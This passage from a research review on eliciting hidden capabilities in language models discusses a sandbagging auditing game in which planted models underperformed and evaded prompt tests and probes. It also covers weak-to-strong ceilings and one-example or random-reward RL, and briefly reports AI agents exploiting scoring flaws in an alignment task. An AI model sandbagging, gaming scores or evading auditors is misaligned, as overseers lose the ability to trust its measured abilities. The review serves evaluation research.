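The researchers in these experiments knew which model was hiding an ability, but a real auditor has to decide whether a low score reflects a hidden ability or a missing one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) simulated that situation at the UK government's AI Security Institute, with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which were underperforming and on which tests. One model, Cedar, underperformed on many tests, and another, Oak, on only one, a set of computer-security puzzles solved with software tools. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious.

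In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal states. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model underperforming on purpose.

| Model | True status | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming broadly | 25% | 96% |
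| Oak | Underperforming on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The probabilities may overstate their confidence, since the rules required at least 90% for a detection and at most 50% for a benign model. After the first phase, they nevertheless wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. They had relied mainly on checking whether different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) caused large jumps in the score. These prompts raised Cedar's score less than they raised some benign models' scores, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised a benign model's score. A deception probe did point to Cedar, but the testers did not trust it enough to act on it.

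Testers can overestimate what a model should be able to do, as they did with Yew. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The testers expected more from a model of that apparent size and treated its ordinary failures as suspicious, even though they had the plain Llama 3.1 8B available for comparison throughout.

Training was much more informative. For each test, the testers chose a problem that the model found difficult and fine-tuned the model on one transcript of a stronger model solving it. Whenever they did this on a test where Cedar was underperforming, its score rose above the one it reached with the password. They ran out of time before trying it on the security puzzles. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by 35 percentage points, which they think would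 have been enough to identify Oak. They say a single correct demonstration of the task is enough to recover the full performance of both underperforming models.

Two models are a small sample for estimating how reliable this method is. A method that detects only half of all hidden abilities would still find them in both models one time in four. The testers also kept whichever training checkpoint scored highest on the test, so some of each gain may be luck.

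Training on a different task helped only Cedar. Fine-tuning it on a science question raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 points and on tic-tac-toe by 41. Training Oak on reasoning problems raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not change its score on the security puzzles, probably because Oak was not underperforming on reasoning and the training gave it nothing relevant to unlearn. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had brought out hidden abilities in some earlier studies, lowered many models' scores and raised none.

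This is a serious limitation for tests of dangerous abilities. A developer may have plenty of correct answers to school science questions and none for the steps of a novel attack. If a model could be underperforming selectively, success on the science questions is weak evidence about its ability to plan the attack. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, training on one subject did improve performance on others, but the lock covered all of those subjects.

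Training also raised the scores of some models that were not deliberately underperforming. One demonstration added 10 points to Baobab's score on difficult science questions, and the testers still believed it was hiding something. The plain Llama 3.1 8B also gained 10 points on one set of reasoning problems. Most of the models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by repeating one memorised game. A large gain after a single demonstration could therefore mean that the model had been deliberately underperforming, that it had an ability it ordinarily failed to show, or that it copied the answer. Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers may find it easier to remove underperformance than to detect it, and recommend training on the test task itself where feasible.

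### How far planted abilities resemble natural ones

Researchers can use a planted ability to measure how often a method succeeds on abilities hidden in the same way. If the ability is poorly hidden, almost any method will look good. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that when a planted ability is trivial to bring out, success shows only how weak the model's defences are, and gives no reason to expect the same success on more capable models.

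Natural abilities may often be harder to reach. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, which gave RL some correct answers to build on, and a real case might not offer any. They also trained their locked models to do each task well whenever the password was present, so the good behaviour was probably easy to reach and one demonstration could bring it out. An ability picked up incidentally during ordinary training may need more. For that reason, they consider their results on demonstrations less informative about abilities that a model merely fails to show than about abilities it deliberately conceals.

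To test one version of this worry, the researchers compared very small models locked by later fine-tuning with models that had learned the locked behaviour from the start. Both groups did a simplified task, applying sequences of made-up functions to numbers. The second group needed two to four times as much data to reach the same level, but relatively few examples still unlocked it. The researchers also replaced the password with a change of language and notation, so that the model solved mathematics well in English and badly in Spanish. A few good Spanish answers removed the difference.

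The cause of the underperformance seems to matter as well. Le and colleagues compared models that underperform because of an instruction, a password or RL, and found that each type had its own direction in the internal states, nearly unrelated to the others. Applying the direction from an instructed model to a password-locked one recovered about 0% of the gap. Within each type, the method generally worked well, including on models trained by RL to underperform whenever the prompt suggested a test. But when RL had spread the underperformance over a whole written answer instead of a single choice, the method failed in three of four runs. An auditor who has calibrated a method on one type of planted model therefore can't assume it will work on a real model whose type is unknown.

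Recovery can also have an uninteresting cause. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* used a model that underperformed when its instructions told it to. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* examined models of the same type and found that training restored performance because it damaged their ability to follow system prompts at all, so they no longer followed the instruction to give bad answers. The same training would not help a model whose underperformance did not come from an instruction.

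These experiments don't reproduce some of the gaps that occur naturally between a model's measured performance and what it could do. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's large gain on buffer overflows came from better tools rather than from unlocking a hidden ability. Password-locked models hide only what some prompt could reveal, so Greenblatt and colleagues warn that these models may not indicate what a model could do with new tools or further training.

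### Whether the known ability is the maximum

The experimenters know how well the model performs with the password, but not whether it could do better. In the auditing game's security puzzles, for example, Oak solved 28% normally and 41% with its password, a planted gap of 13 points. The model the researchers had made Oak from solved 56%, which suggests that the preparation had weakened Oak even when unlocked. After training on one demonstration, Oak scored about 63%.

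On the scale described at the beginning, that is a recovery of about 270%. Some of the excess over 100% may be ability that the password no longer unlocked, and some may be puzzle-solving skill that the original model had never shown. The demonstration may also have taught the model a useful technique, and keeping the best checkpoint probably added a little. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the researchers knew the size of the gap they had planted but not how much more ability the model had beyond it.

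The choice of known ability also affects how good a method looks. In the task of explaining faulty code, SFT on reference explanations did not fully recover the hidden ability because Greenblatt and colleagues had used RL to produce it. If they had used SFT on the same references instead, the score with the password would have been lower, and SFT would probably have recovered 100% of it, even though the same starting model could have been trained to do better.

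## Comparisons that test the fine-tuning ceiling

Most models have no password, so researchers need another way to judge how much a model could do. Studies of weak-to-strong generalization, where a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, use the strong model's score after SFT on correct labels, called the strong ceiling. If another kind of training gives the same starting model a higher score, the strong ceiling is not a maximum.

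### How the strong ceiling became the reference

Burns and colleagues, working at OpenAI in 2023, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to get the strong ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

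PGR = (student − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's score. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 (100%) if it matches the strong ceiling.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 text-classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On reward modelling, where a model predicts which chatbot reply people will prefer, they usually recovered about 10%. Burns and colleagues also added a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

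Students in later work have mostly stayed below the ceiling too. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a strong model on its own answers to questions it probably knew and on its supervisor's labels for the rest. The strong model scored 90.6% on science questions, against a ceiling of 93.4%, and 83.4% on reading comprehension, against 89.9%. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes the gap between such students and models trained on correct labels as persistent.

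A PGR of 1 means that the student matches a copy of itself trained on correct labels, which may not be the most the model can do. The two are easy to confuse when every student scores below the ceiling. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, for example, explains a PGR of 1 as the student reaching its full capability. The article covers an experiment with small Qwen models, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, and a group of Claude agents then raised it to 0.97 in five more days. The student therefore nearly matched the copy trained on correct labels, but this doesn't show that either was near its limit. Anthropic also reports that the agents exploited flaws in the scoring in ways its researchers had not foreseen, and according to The Decoder's headline, the gains vanished in production.

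Burns and colleagues' own experiments gave a reason to doubt that the strong ceiling is a maximum. They first trained some reward models to continue the text of the conversations, ignoring which replies people had preferred, and then trained them on the preferences. The extra step raised the strong ceiling although the preference labels stayed the same, so the researchers used the higher ceiling to calculate PGR for students that had also had the extra step. On seven text tasks, they also found that putting five worked examples in the prompt was often about as good as fine-tuning for the largest models.

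The strong ceiling could also be too high. EleutherAI, a research organisation, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with Llama 3 8B as the student and found positive PGR on 21 datasets. It also tried relabelling the data with the student, changing the training objective and using probes, but none of these consistently improved the results. EleutherAI suggests that plain weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, wherever the student still fell short of the ceiling, the copy trained on correct labels must have learned something new from them. But failing to find a better method is weak evidence for this, and EleutherAI notes that its results may not hold for larger models.

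### Students that scored above the ceiling

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on answers from the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The small model answered each training question ten times, writing out its reasoning, and the researchers kept only the questions on which enough of the answers agreed. They fine-tuned the large model on the kept answers, had it answer the discarded questions, and kept its consistent answers too. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on both sets of answers.

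Training on the small model's answers without any of this filtering gave an accuracy of 75.20% and a PGR of 7.19%. The two-round method gave 81.50% and 120.50%. These figures are enough to work out the weak score w and the strong ceiling c:

(75.20 − w) / (c − w) = 0.0719

(81.50 − w) / (c − w) = 1.2050

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 6.30 / (c − w) = 1.1331, so the gap c − w is 5.56 points. The weak score is then 75.20 − 0.0719 × 5.56 = 74.80%, and the ceiling is 80.36%. Both match the values Shi and colleagues list.

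A PGR above 100% depends on that ceiling. If the large model could really reach 90% with the best possible training, the gap would be 15.2 points instead of 5.56, and the student's gain of 6.7 points would be a PGR of 44%. The PGR of the student trained without filtering would fall from 7% to less than 3%, although neither student's accuracy would have changed.

The two-round method beat the ceiling in three of the four combinations of model and maths test that Shi and colleagues tried.

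| Strong model and test | Weak score | Strong ceiling | Best student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 80.4% | 81.5% | 121% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH (harder problems) | 23.8% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 121% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 90% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 127% |

The leads over the ceiling are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the best Llama student solved about 15 more than the ceiling model did. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of about one percentage point, roughly the size of the lead. The student's 81.5% was also the best result from 16 settings of the two agreement thresholds. Ten of the 16 beat the ceiling, one tied and five fell short, so the lead is less likely to come only from picking a lucky setting. But all 16 were compared with the same ceiling score, which came from one training run. If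 that run went badly, every student would look better. On MATH, the DeepSeek student's PGR was 127% on 500 problems, but 107% when Shi and colleagues tested the same model on about 5,000.

It is also unclear how much of the extra score reflected latent knowledge. The student started from a base model, while the supervisor was an "Instruct" model, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. The supervisor's worked solutions may have taught the student some of what the supervisor learned from that extra training. Still, if the lead is real, SFT on correct answers had not reached the highest score that training could get from the base model.

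Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of comparisons in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained reward models from the Llama and Qwen families on six datasets that record which of two replies is better, each time using a small model to supervise a larger one. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty that keeps the student's internal states close to those it had before fine-tuning. Averaged over the twelve combinations, the students scored 0.11 points above the strong ceiling on new examples from the same dataset, which is effectively a tie.

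The results vary widely around the average, however. The ANCHOR student beat the ceiling in seven of the twelve combinations. With Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful replies, its PGR was 163%, or about two points above the ceiling. Even plain training on the weak labels gave a PGR of 146% there. With Qwen on HelpSteer3, a dataset about helpful replies, the ANCHOR student recovered only about 10% of the gap and was about three points below the ceiling.

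PGR becomes nearly meaningless when the weak score and the ceiling are close. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the ANCHOR student scored 2.21 points higher than its supervisor and got a PGR of about 2,700%. The ceiling was therefore less than a tenth of a point above the supervisor's score, even though the student's result shows that at least two more points were possible. In theory the ceiling can be lower than the weak score. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that in one mathematical setting, a large model that starts from random weights learns practically nothing from correct labels and ends up worse than the weak supervisor. This is an extreme case, since real language models start from pretrained weights, but it shows that training on correct labels does not guarantee a high score.

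Le, Cao and colleagues also tested each student on other datasets of the same broad kind. For example, a student trained on one collection of helpfulness judgements was tested on another. The ANCHOR students fell 5.45 points short of the ceiling on average. The researchers attribute only 0.23 points of that to the weak labels, so most of the shortfall would have remained with correct labels from the original dataset. A strong ceiling measured on one dataset may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the same fine-tuned model would do on a slightly different version of the task.

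### Training with no labels at all

Someone who wants to check a ceiling can also take the outside labels away and see how far the score drops. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned pretrained models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true/false labels that fit together. It works as follows:

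1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels, and correct any contradictions between them. Two different answers to the same maths problem, for instance, cannot both be right.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and put the other labelled examples in the model's prompt. Give it the label that the model then considers most likely.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest overall score.
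4. Compute the overall score of the whole set: a weight, at first 50, times the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives each label when it sees all the others, minus the number of contradictions.
5. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a certain probability, which is lower for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on. Then return to step 2.

When the search ends, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has settled on.

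Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The second compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. Consistency requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. The search selects the labelling in which honesty and correct code are more harmless, because a pretrained model given one of these labels can easily predict the other. The labelling in which lying and cheating are more harmless is just as consistent, but the model assigns it a lower probability because of what it has learned about the word "harmless".

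The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after training on three kinds of label. The first three tasks have correct labels for comparison, while the fourth has ordinary human judgements, one per example.

| Task | Correct or human labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 78.1% (correct) | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true? | 92.0% (correct) | 90.9% | 81.9% |
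| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (correct) | 79.7% | 77.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% | 65.2% |

On the three tasks with correct labels, ICM came within about one point of the strong ceiling but did not beat it. This is some evidence that the ceiling is about right for these tasks, since two very different sources of labels led to nearly the same score. But both procedures end with the same kind of fine-tuning, and in both the model answers true or false without writing out any reasoning, so both could miss the same knowledge. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the benchmark material may have been in the models' pretraining data.

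On the fourth task, treating human judgements as correct labels would have set the ceiling too low, because training on them gave a score 2.5 points lower than training on no outside labels. When identifying the sex of a blog's author, the five annotators were right on only 60% of the test examples, while the model reached about 80% with either ICM or correct labels. However, when Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels on average but did worse on maths and coding.

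ICM depends on the wanted concept already being prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing because the model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun, although a few correct labels would have revealed the rule.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied data in which something other than truth is the most prominent feature. They took pairs of right and wrong maths solutions and added a statement that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2, probably because those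 features are less prominent to the models. In another test, they prompted the models to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the unsupervised methods produced labels that agreed better with the speaker's political leaning than with the facts.

Other properties of real data also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues trained detectors for malicious computer commands on examples that were nearly all safe, as they would be in practice. No method trained on those examples scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers mixed political opinions with maths problems, the methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions, which have no correct answer, as on the maths.

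In these harder conditions, the unsupervised methods scored below references that used correct labels. Correct labels identify which feature a method should follow, and nothing in an unlabelled dataset does this. The tests covered prompting methods and probes but no method that fine-tunes the model, so they don't show directly how ICM followed by SFT would perform. But one of the prompting methods builds up its own labels over several rounds, and earlier work had found these about as accurate as ICM's. People are most tempted to use an unsupervised score as an estimate of the ceiling when they have no correct labels, and without those labels they wouldn't notice that the method had followed the wrong feature.

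### Why correct labels can give too low a score

Whether the training answers included reasoning affected the ceiling more than anything else in these experiments. Shi and colleagues measured a strong ceiling on GSM8K of 80.4% with worked solutions and 30.9% with final answers only. (Their caption names the DeepSeek models, but the scores with reasoning are those of Llama 3.) The labels were correct both times, so the gap comes from the answer format. Part of it arises at test time, because a model that has learned to write out its steps can also do so on new problems.

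Many published ceilings were measured on models that had to answer immediately. Burns and colleagues' tasks, apart from the chess puzzles, required only a classification or a preference score, and Wen and colleagues' tasks required a single true or false. A ceiling of 78% for judging maths solutions is the most that SFT achieved when the model had to judge immediately. The same model might do considerably better if it could first work through the problem.

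Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained Llama models to answer factual questions from memory. Before training, they sorted the facts into five groups by how often the pretrained model completed them correctly. Accuracy on new questions rose as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then usually fell as it grew further. Llama 3 8B, when trained on facts it had never completed correctly, scored almost 9 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. They also report a fall of up to 14%, but the training sets in that comparison differ both in size and in how well the model knew the facts.

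The choice of facts mattered at the larger size. The model scored 45.5% after training on 1,920 facts that the pretrained model had never got right, and 57.5% after training on the same number of facts that it had got right between a quarter and half of the time. All of the training answers were correct. On questions that the pretrained model could already answer reliably, the model trained on unknown facts got 83% right, compared with 93% for a model trained on well-known facts.

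Ye and colleagues then tested whether the lost knowledge was recoverable. They reset the weights that fine-tuning had changed the most to their pretrained values, without further training. Restoring 20% of the weights in the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts raised its accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%, and restoring 40% raised it to 55.4%. At 60%, the model stopped working almost entirely. On GSM8K, restoring 10% of the weights raised a fine-tuned model's score from 57.7% to 59.6%.

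This is the most direct evidence that SFT on correct answers can set a ceiling too low. The restored weights came from the original model, so restoring them could not have taught the model any new facts. Training on fewer or better-known facts avoids much of the damage but apparently not all. Among the restored models, the best score was 59.3% before restoration and 62.2% after. Choosing the best fraction to restore after seeing the test scores inflates the second figure somewhat.

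There is less direct evidence on whether a model can struggle to learn from correct answers that solve a problem differently than it would. The closest test is Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment on explaining faulty code, where the model recovered its hidden ability from explanations written by another copy of itself but not from GPT-4's. Shi and colleagues' result is consistent with the same effect. Their student learned partly from a smaller Llama model and partly from a fine-tuned copy of itself, while the ceiling model learned from the benchmark's reference answers. But the two training sets did not contain the same questions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of answer style.

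Wen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the kind of error in the labels. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was as accurate as ICM's. Models trained on ICM's labels did substantially better, so two equally accurate training sets can give different scores. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. This does not establish that errors in human labels caused the low score on helpful and harmless replies. Testing that would require correcting the human labels and training again.

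A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the maths results. Shi and colleagues trained their students on the same pool of questions as the ceiling model, minus those on which the answers disagreed too much. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, adding data beyond a few hundred examples usually made results worse. A shortage can still matter on other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples to unlock a model.

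Overfitting is well documented, but mostly for students that learn from flawed labels. On the text tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the best point, as judged by the correct labels, raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a small network trained on a weaker network's labels. With 75 examples, it memorised all of them and did about as well on new ones as its supervisor. With 2,000 it did better than the supervisor, and with 20,000 it improved early and then got worse as training continued. A student trained on flawed labels gradually learns its supervisor's mistakes. A model trained on correct labels has no such mistakes to copy, although it can still memorise individual examples or lose older knowledge.

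ANCHOR's results suggest that it can help to limit how far fine-tuning moves a model, but they do not show why some of its students beat the ceiling. The direct test would be to train on correct labels with the same penalty and see whether the ceiling rises too. Likewise, someone could train Shi and colleagues' large model on reference solutions to only the questions that survived filtering. Burns and colleagues made a similar adjustment by giving the ceiling model the same extra training on conversations as the student. Without such adjustments, a student's lead over the ceiling could come from better labels, a better choice of questions or a better training method.

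## Experiments on how little training brings an ability out

An estimated ceiling can also be too high if fine-tuning taught the model part of the task. To check for this, researchers limit how much training can add. If a model improves a lot after training on very little information, most of the ability was probably already in its weights. In experiments where researchers had deliberately hidden an ability in a model, one demonstration was often enough to bring it out, but those researchers knew what was hidden. With an ordinary model, researchers have to work out how much of the ability the training could have supplied.

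### Training a handful of weights

One way to limit training is to change only a few of the model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measures the gap between a model's score after pretraining alone and its score after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of this gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The paper reports the same pattern across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

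If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits. The answers to 1,000 four-choice questions take 2 bits each, or 2,000 bits in all, so 100 parameters can't store them all. They could store 800 answers, though, and guessing the other 200 would bring the score to 85%. Testers prevent this by using test questions that were left out of training. The same limit applies to the facts behind the answers. If each question depends on a different fact, 100 parameters can't have added all 1,000 facts to the model.

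Choosing the parameters at random matters because selecting the most useful 100 out of 8 billion could itself encode about 2,800 more bits.

The storage limit does not rule out teaching a short general rule. The formula F=1.8C+32 has nine characters, or 72 bits in ordinary text encoding, and is enough to answer any number of questions about converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A model that could multiply and add but had never seen the formula might go from failing all these questions to answering them all. Training would have taught it something new, but the model would already have had most of the skill involved, including reading the question and doing the arithmetic.

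The argument also weakens as the number of parameters grows. Ten thousand parameters can store 160,000 bits, enough for the answers to 80,000 four-choice questions. The first half of the gap is therefore much better evidence of latent knowledge than the rest, which the model may have learned from the training.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with RL. They fixed a set of random weight changes in advance and trained only how much of each to apply. Training 13 numbers, or 208 bits, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The model solved about 200 more of the 1,319 problems, so the trained numbers held roughly one bit per additional problem solved, far too little to store the numerical answers.

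Training the same 13 parameters with SFT reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT wastes capacity on learning the wording and layout of the worked solutions, whereas a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per answer.

### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) limited the amount of training data instead. Reinforcement learning on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score. Most of the other problems they tried also raised the score by about 30 points or more when used alone, so the result did not depend on finding one special example.

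In one of the best training examples, the task is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The model was already very likely to do all the steps before the final cube root correctly. It learned to give the listed answer within 100 training steps, but its score on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand training steps after that.

The model wrote 1,024 answers to the problem at every step, nearly two million over the longest run, but the rewards depended only on whether each answer matched one listed number. Together, the rewards could not give the model any more outside information than that number. An attacker who wanted to bring out an ability this way would need very little data but might still need considerable computing.

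Wang and colleagues then changed the listed answer. The exact value is about 12.699, and the dataset gives 12.8.

| Training on the sail problem | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for answering 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward for answering 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Reward for answering 4 | 57.0% |
| Reward for answering 929725 | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a push towards more varied output | 63.4% |

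The condition in the last row raised the score by 27 points without giving the model any information about the answer. Providing a correct or nearly correct answer added only about 10 more. These scores are the best reached during each run, so they slightly overstate performance. A control run with every training term switched off scored 39.8%.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Other researchers deliberately used rewards that were no guide to the right answer. In the usual form of this training, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three rewards that Shao and colleagues used in *Spurious Rewards*. One is a coin toss, another rewards only incorrect answers, and the third rewards answers that match one of the model's common mistakes. Shao and colleagues found that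 Qwen2.5-Math could improve substantially even with random or incorrect rewards.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose using coin-toss rewards to measure latent ability in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They prove that a reward drawn independently of the question, the answer and the earlier training contains no information about which answers are correct. Replacing the answer key would not change the possible courses of training or their probabilities. Any improvement must therefore come from what the model already contains and the information in the questions and instructions.

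One experiment tested the effects of correct and random rewards on saved copies of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its original training, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. Early in pretraining, both kinds of reward raised scores by only about half a point on average. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3. Shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected text, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

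The effect was unstable. Four of the eight runs on that last copy produced most of the gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. Averaged over runs, random rewards added more than 10 points at only three of the twelve mid-training copies, and at one they lowered the score by 11.8 points. A poor result with random rewards is also hard to interpret. The copy from the end of pretraining may already have had most of the skill it showed after training with correct rewards, or that training may have taught it the skill, and its result with random rewards is consistent with both.

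One possible explanation is that more capable models write more correct answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. Mao and colleagues tested this by training the copies from the end of pretraining and the start of mid-training on the same answers with the same random rewards. On one set of answers, the later copy gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier copy gained 2.9. On the other set, they gained 4.5 and 0.6. Answer quality therefore can't explain the whole difference, and some of it must come from the weights.

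In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had no mathematics to practise on, so training can only have strengthened a general way of responding. Picking the best run requires correct answers, but the choice adds at most 5 bits of information.

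### Leaked questions and answer formats

Some of these gains may have occurred because the model had seen the test questions in pretraining. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes earlier work that found substantial contamination of this kind between the Qwen-Math models and MATH500. On this view, random rewards help the model recall memorised solutions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes a switch from reasoning to recall to particular layers of the network. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it is better evidence of how recall might work than of how much of the gain recall explains.

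Training on random rewards can, in a narrow sense, bring out latent knowledge when it brings out memorised answers, because those answers are already in the weights. But knowing the answers to a test is weak evidence of how the model would do on new problems. A ceiling estimated from leaked questions would therefore be too high for any practical purpose, even though the training had taught the model nothing.

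Leakage can't explain all the results, because Mao and colleagues generated new problems. But their main experiments used OLMo models, so leakage could still have contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH500. The evidence on random rewards is also mixed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites a study in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

Learning the answer format probably explains another large part of the gains. Before training, Wang and colleagues' model responded to one MATH500 problem by restating the question and repeating the word "Highlight", and it never gave an answer. They acknowledge that format correction may account for most of the improvement from some of their single examples, and that it explains much of the gain from the full dataset. But they maintain that training on the sail problem added a clear improvement beyond format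 correction.

The 13-parameter result has a similar weakness. Morris and colleagues' main comparison starts from a score of 76% before training, but their results table gives the same model 88.2% on GSM8K before training, a figure taken from another study. From that higher baseline, training 13 parameters adds less than 4 points. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score across six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

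Training that corrects the format of a model's answers is still elicitation, since the model could already do the mathematics. But a better prompt might have achieved the same thing. To show that training brought out more than a better prompt would, researchers need to compare the trained model with the original model given its best prompt rather than a plain question.

### Other models and subjects

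Most of the striking results come from Qwen models and mathematics. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Wang and colleagues' sail problem raised its MATH500 score only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on all 1,209 problems did no better, at 43.2%, so one example could still replace the full set, but the gains were much smaller than with Qwen. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, though differences in design could also matter.

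The random-token result carried over to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On ordinary arithmetic problems, random rewards also produced large gains in late copies of OLMo-3 7B, but had little effect on any copy of the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B that Mao and colleagues tested.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that RL on one mathematics problem improved reasoning in subjects far from mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared Qwen and Llama on mathematics and logic puzzles and found that training on one example worked only when the model was already well suited to the task. Both models improved substantially on two of the kinds of logic puzzle. If the single example brings out existing ability, we would expect it to work only on tasks that suit the model, so the method may do nothing for a task the model is bad at.

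### Measuring the information in bits

Counting examples is a crude way to measure how much training has added, because 50 examples of one task may contain far more information than 50 of another. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance. On some tasks, accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples, while others needed thousands. The score before training did not predict which tasks would need few examples.

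Donoway and colleagues count bits instead. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits are needed to encode the correct answer, given the probability the model assigned to it. They add up these bits and subtract the number needed to encode the same number of new answers with the trained model. The difference, called excess description length, is the information that the model absorbed and can use on new questions.

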